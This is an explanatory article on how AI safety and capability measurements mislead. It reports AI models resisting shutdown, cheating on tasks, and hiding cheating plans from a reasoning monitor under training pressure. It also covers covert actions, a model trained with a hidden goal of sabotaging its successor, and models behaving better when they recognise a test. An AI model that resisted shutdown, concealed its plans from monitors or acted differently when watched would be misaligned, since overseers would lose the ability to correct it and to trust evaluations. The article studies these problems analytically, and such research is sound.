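Reward hacking can also make evaluations hard to interpret. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

The scoring rule can matter a lot. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person 32 hours. It completes 30 honestly, cheats on 40 and fails the other 30.

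| Scoring rule | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure | 30 of 100 (30%) | Below 32 hours |
| Attempts with cheating don't count | 30 of 60 (50%) | 32 hours |
| Cheating counts as success | 70 of 100 (70%) | Above 32 hours |

The highest of METR's three estimates for the same model is about 24 times the lowest. METR also considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher estimates would be doubtful even without the cheating.

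A company that wants work done as it asked should count cheating as failure. But this can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Excluding the attempts with cheating could overestimate ability, since models may cheat mostly on the tasks they find hardest. A better test of ability would be to close the loophole and run the same tasks again.

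### Sparse autoencoders

One response to misleading scores is to look inside the model to find out how it produces its answers. This is difficult because a single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. It represents the model's internal activity as a combination of features from a large set, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can understand, such as a mention of a city.

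Nobody has a formula for whether a person can understand a feature, so researchers train the autoencoder on two proxies. In simplified form, training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × total activity of the features

The reconstruction error is how much of the original activity the features fail to reproduce. The other term rewards sparsity, or using few features, and λ sets the weight of that term.

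Both proxies can improve while the features become harder to interpret. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active for "short". But if the "short" feature also encodes the first letter, the other feature can stay inactive. The reconstruction is just as accurate, and the autoencoder uses one feature instead of two. A researcher looking at the feature for words that begin with S could wrongly conclude that the language model did not represent the first letter of "short". This problem is called feature absorption.

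In 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested whether autoencoders that score better on the usual proxies, reconstruction and sparsity, are also more useful. Their benchmark, SAEBench, uses eight measures, including how well an autoencoder separates different concepts and whether researchers can use it to remove particular knowledge from a model. They compared more than 200 autoencoders and found that better proxy scores did not reliably lead to better results in practical uses. Matryoshka autoencoders did slightly worse on the proxies but much better at separating concepts, and their advantage grew with their size.

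SAEBench's measures are also proxies for what researchers want to know. They are more informative partly because researchers did not train these autoencoders to do well on them, but this could change if the benchmark became popular enough.

### Training against a measure of mechanism

Measuring how a system works can reveal that its score is misleading, but the measurement can also become misleading if developers train on it. Suppose a detector examines a model's internal activity and flags 90 per cent of attempts in which the model cheats and 10 per cent of honest ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of cheating. If the developers penalise the model for every flag, it can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by cheating in ways the detector misses. If the detector then flags 10 per cent of both kinds of attempt, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the developers can't tell from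 a lack of flags whether the model still cheats.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found something like this in 2025, using a model's written reasoning instead of its internal activity. A second model searched that reasoning for plans to cheat on programming tasks. The first model often stated these plans openly. When the researchers penalised such plans during training, moderate pressure helped. With too much pressure, the model still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan.

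Developers can keep a detector out of training and use it only to check the finished model. If they train several versions and release the one with the fewest flags, they are still optimising against the detector, but much less strongly than if they trained on it. Suppose one version in a thousand cheats in a way the detector can't see. Among 20 independently trained versions, the chance that at least one cheats this way is about 2 per cent, so the chance of releasing such a model is no higher. Training on the detector has no such limit, because each adjustment can make undetected cheating more common.

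## Rates of misbehaviour in AI safety tests

Before companies release a language model, they and outside evaluators test whether it lies, sabotages work or resists control. They usually put the model in an invented situation where it could misbehave, repeat the test many times, and report the share of runs in which it did. A model that misbehaves in 79 of 100 runs sounds much more dangerous than one that misbehaves in 4 of 1,000.

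A high rate of misbehaviour may reflect a lasting tendency that would also appear elsewhere, but it could also come from a confusing prompt or a scenario that leaves the model few other options. A low rate may mean that the model is safe, or that it recognised the test and behaved differently because of it.

### The shutdown experiments

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) describe experiments at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. They gave models a set of simple maths problems and, partway through, showed them a message saying that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs.

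The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still interfered with shutdown in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed the instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never interfered, whether or not they were given the instruction.

Critics replied that the prompt also told the models to finish the problems, which they couldn't do after a shutdown. The prompt may not have made clear which instruction took priority. The models may instead have had a strong tendency to finish tasks, or a preference for staying on. The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming that the tendency or preference is strong enough to override a clear instruction.

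| Experiment | Unclear instructions | Tendency to finish tasks | Preference for staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task | Interferes | Interferes | Interferes |
| Shutdown interrupts the task, but has clear priority | Complies | Interferes | Interferes |
| Shutdown comes after the task | Complies | Complies | Interferes |

The first experiment can't distinguish between the explanations, no matter how many times it is repeated. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports versions of all three experiments, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each condition.

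| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Shutdown message during the task | 7% |
| Same, with advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Same, with clear priority for shutdown and an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| Same, with a warning that a newer model would replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown message after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs each. The 7 per cent looks worse than it is because the DeepMind team counted any response other than immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to save answers first, whereas Palisade had counted only successful interference.

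These results are good evidence that these models have no strong preference for staying on. If Gemini had such a preference, it should have resisted shutdown after finishing the task too. Full compliance when shutdown had clear priority counts against a tendency to finish tasks at any cost. But that condition also explained how to comply. Gemini had sometimes stopped responding altogether, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown, so the explanation may account for part of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent.

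Google DeepMind acknowledges that a mild preference for staying on could still have gone unnoticed. If an instruction is strong enough to reduce resistance to zero, a weak preference has no visible effect. Such a preference could show more easily under Palisade's prompts. When Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade told models that they were the only copy and would "never run again", every model tested interfered substantially more often. But the researchers think the models probably inferred that such an unrealistic situation was fictional.

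A reader of Palisade's post described the task as a points system that gave the model points for allowing a shutdown. With this prompt, o3 interfered in none of 100 runs, and adding a "never run again" warning made no difference. The reader had refined the wording on other models, so the o3 result isn't just due to trying prompts until one worked. It suggests that the models' training to complete scored tasks explains more of the interference than a preference for staying on does.

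### Palisade's later tests

Palisade then tested 13 models with clearer instructions. The philosopher David Thorstad summarises the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted it in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if that interrupted its task lowered the rate only to 67 per cent. Telling it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2 per cent.

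Unclear instructions can explain the results for o3 and GPT-5, but not those for Grok 4, because a person told to stop even in the middle of a task would understand what to do. In the 2025 experiments, OpenAI's codex-mini had similarly interfered with shutdown in 47 per cent of runs despite an instruction to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". A strong tendency to finish tasks fits the results for Grok 4 and codex-mini better.

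Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer that future models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe:

- nothing harmful depended on the models' choice
- the evidence comes from one study of one task
- most of the resistance that remained came from one model out of 13
- DeepMind's clearer instructions removed the resistance completely

The last point is weaker than it looks, because DeepMind didn't test Grok 4.

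People also disagree about how reassuring it is if models resist shutdown only to finish a task. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that staying on is useful for almost any goal, so a model that resists to finish its task is already following the reasoning that safety researchers worry about. On this view, clear instructions override that reasoning for now but may not always. A DeepMind researcher replied that resisting because a current task requires it is different from a general tendency to stay on. The condition in which shutdown came after the task supports the researcher's view of these models, but it can't settle the commenter's prediction about more capable ones.

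### The comparison with ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), makes a broader criticism of studies like these, comparing them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new phrase, but she could have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both.

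The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show that another chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences. He filmed every interaction between Nim and his trainers, and the videos showed that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange. Terrace suggested that apes had learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted. Counting signs could not have ruled this out, but the videos could show how much the trainers had contributed because they recorded what came before each sign.

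Summerfield and colleagues argue that much of the research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that developers didn't intend) relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. For example, one study reported that models cheated at chess, but its definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. In another, researchers told a model to answer certain questions wrongly, and it did. This shows that the model could underperform on purpose, but not that it would do so without the instruction.

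They see the shutdown experiments as a case of conflicting instructions with a frightening story attached. As a control, they propose giving a model the same kind of conflict in a harmless setting, such as telling it to recommend one dessert but also that another is better. If models waver just as often over desserts, the shutdown rate is mostly evidence about how models handle conflicting instructions. DeepMind tested the same idea by keeping the shutdown and removing the conflict.

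The criticism applies less to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures. If a company claims that its model never blackmails anyone, one clear case refutes the claim, even if the testers had to contrive a scenario to find it. But the rate of blackmail in that scenario is a poor estimate of how often the model would do it in ordinary use. "Lessons from a Chimp" also acknowledges that its comparison with ape research has limits, because apes' abilities stayed the same while those of AI models are growing quickly. It accepts that researchers may sometimes have to publish early for that reason.

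Their objection to words such as "deceive" and "pretend" is harder to apply, because deception is difficult to define without mentioning beliefs. They accept the word where an experiment shows that a model represents the truth internally while stating something false. This requirement is reasonable but often difficult to meet.

### Evaluation awareness

Low rates of misbehaviour are difficult to interpret for a different reason. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's recognition that it is in a test. If a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, then

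measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 10 = 8 per cent. If a later version recognises 80 per cent of tests, the rate falls to 2 per cent, although the model's disposition hasn't changed. Similarly, a witness who becomes more cautious makes fewer identifications without any change in memory.

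| | Runs with awareness | Misbehaviour in other runs | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| New model that recognises more tests | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| New model that behaves better | 20% | 2.5% | 2% |

Unlike the measured rate of misbehaviour, the rate in runs where the model doesn't recognise the test can distinguish the two new models. This comparison works best if the two kinds of run are otherwise similar, but they may not be, because the most tempting scenarios may also be the most obvious tests. Leaving out the runs where the model recognises the test would then leave mostly mild temptations and make the model look safer than it is.

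Researchers also need to know which runs involved awareness. The easiest method is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may register a test without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared written signs of awareness with internal activity in six openly available models. A simple detector applied to the internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an area under the ROC curve above 0.7 for every model. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The detector's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the answer would mention a test, with correlations always below 0.19.

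This is a reason not to rely on written remarks, but the detector may not have measured awareness either. The ordinary prompts came from real conversations and the test prompts from benchmarks of mathematics, truthfulness and honesty, so the detector could have responded to the style of exam questions. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier study, saying that a network can sort indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

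### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a joint study of training meant to prevent scheming. As a proxy for scheming, the researchers used covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). They taught versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 situations unlike those used in training.

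Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) also gives the share of runs in which the models' reasoning explicitly mentioned an evaluation.

| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions an evaluation | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, but awareness of being evaluated also rose. To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being evaluated and less common when they inserted such remarks. This shows that awareness affected behaviour, but it doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from awareness.

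The figures in the table put an upper limit on how much of the improvement stated awareness can explain. If every trained o3 run that mentioned an evaluation would otherwise have included a covert action, the rate after training would have been at most 0.4 + 4.5 = 4.9 per cent, still far below the 13 per cent before training. For o4-mini the limit is 5.8 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent before training. (This assumes that both rows describe the same runs.) Stated awareness therefore can't explain most of the improvement in o3. Unstated awareness might, but the study didn't measure it directly.

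The improvement was smaller on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, where the training cut deception by about half, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI suggests that awareness of being evaluated may be one reason for the difference, but warns that it measured deception differently in this test, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable.

The researchers also gave the training against scheming to a version of o4-mini that they had deliberately trained to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. Afterwards the model consistently followed the rules, but the researchers still found cases in which it broke them to pursue the hidden goal when they searched harder. A low rate of misbehaviour on the first tests would therefore have been a poor reason to conclude that the goal was gone. The model did not try to resist the training, and one that did might be harder to correct.

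Models' awareness of being tested can also rise without safety training. During an experimental OpenAI training run aimed only at improving capabilities, the share of samples that mentioned an evaluation rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent. If a model never misbehaved when it was aware of being tested, this change alone would cut its measured rate of misbehaviour by about a fifth.

### Changing awareness inside the model

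Companies now report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the testing documents they publish with new models. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company also tried to reduce awareness directly. Researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that accompany recognition of a test, suppressed them, and ran the tests again.

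*Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that system card, quotes the finding that suppressing the patterns led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly helping with misuse and following harmful instructions from whoever had set up the model. Suppression had little effect in other tests. The model's awareness of being tested may therefore have been hiding some misbehaviour. Anthropic also offers a more reassuring explanation. The model may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same in real use. Suppressing the same patterns during real attempts at misuse could help to separate these explanations. If the model became more willing to help there too, the reassuring explanation would be more likely.

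According to the commentary, suppression reduced what the model said about being tested but had much less effect on unstated awareness, so a small change in behaviour may only mean that most of the awareness remained. Strong interventions can also damage a model in general, so that its answers no longer show how it would normally behave. Heidari and colleagues found that one of their models returned empty answers at some settings. Comparing the results with those of equally strong but random changes would help researchers distinguish the effect of suppressing awareness from the effect of general damage.

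The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, used internal evidence to estimate how common evaluation awareness was. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that a judge linked internal signs of awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema criticises the card for including almost nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

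The rate of misbehaviour in runs without awareness depends heavily on whether awareness goes with more misbehaviour or less. Suppose 43 per cent of runs involve awareness and the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2 per cent. If all the misbehaviour happened in the runs without awareness, the rate in those runs would be 2/0.57, or about 3.5 per cent. If it all happened in the runs with awareness, the rate in the runs without it would be zero.

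Even the 43 per cent may be too low. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes the same criticism of an earlier card, and adds that most of the automated judges came from the same family as the model they assessed, so they may share its blind spots. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

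### Telling the model about the test

A simpler way to vary awareness is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The newer model cheated less even without the added line, but the experiment suggests that its behaviour also depended much more on whether it was told about the test. The work took only a couple of days and used the most revealing change from earlier experiments, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

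OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a different pattern when they tested whether six models respected warnings they came across during long tasks. All six did worse in the test than in similar situations from real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases.

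A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than its awareness of being tested. Models respected the warnings in 61.3 per cent of the runs in which they guessed the purpose correctly. They respected them in only 22.8 per cent of the runs in which they guessed that the test measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warnings for planted instructions. In a separate experiment, telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Their performance improved substantially when they were told the correct purpose and worsened substantially when they were told a wrong one.

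Awareness can therefore raise the measured rate of misbehaviour as well as lower it. It may have raised the rate in the shutdown experiments too. In 89 per cent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite being instructed in advance to allow shutdown, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

Comparing tests with real use avoids having to decide what a model has recognised, but it requires real situations that match the test. Hsu and Arnesen matched them only approximately, so harder test cases could explain some of the gap.
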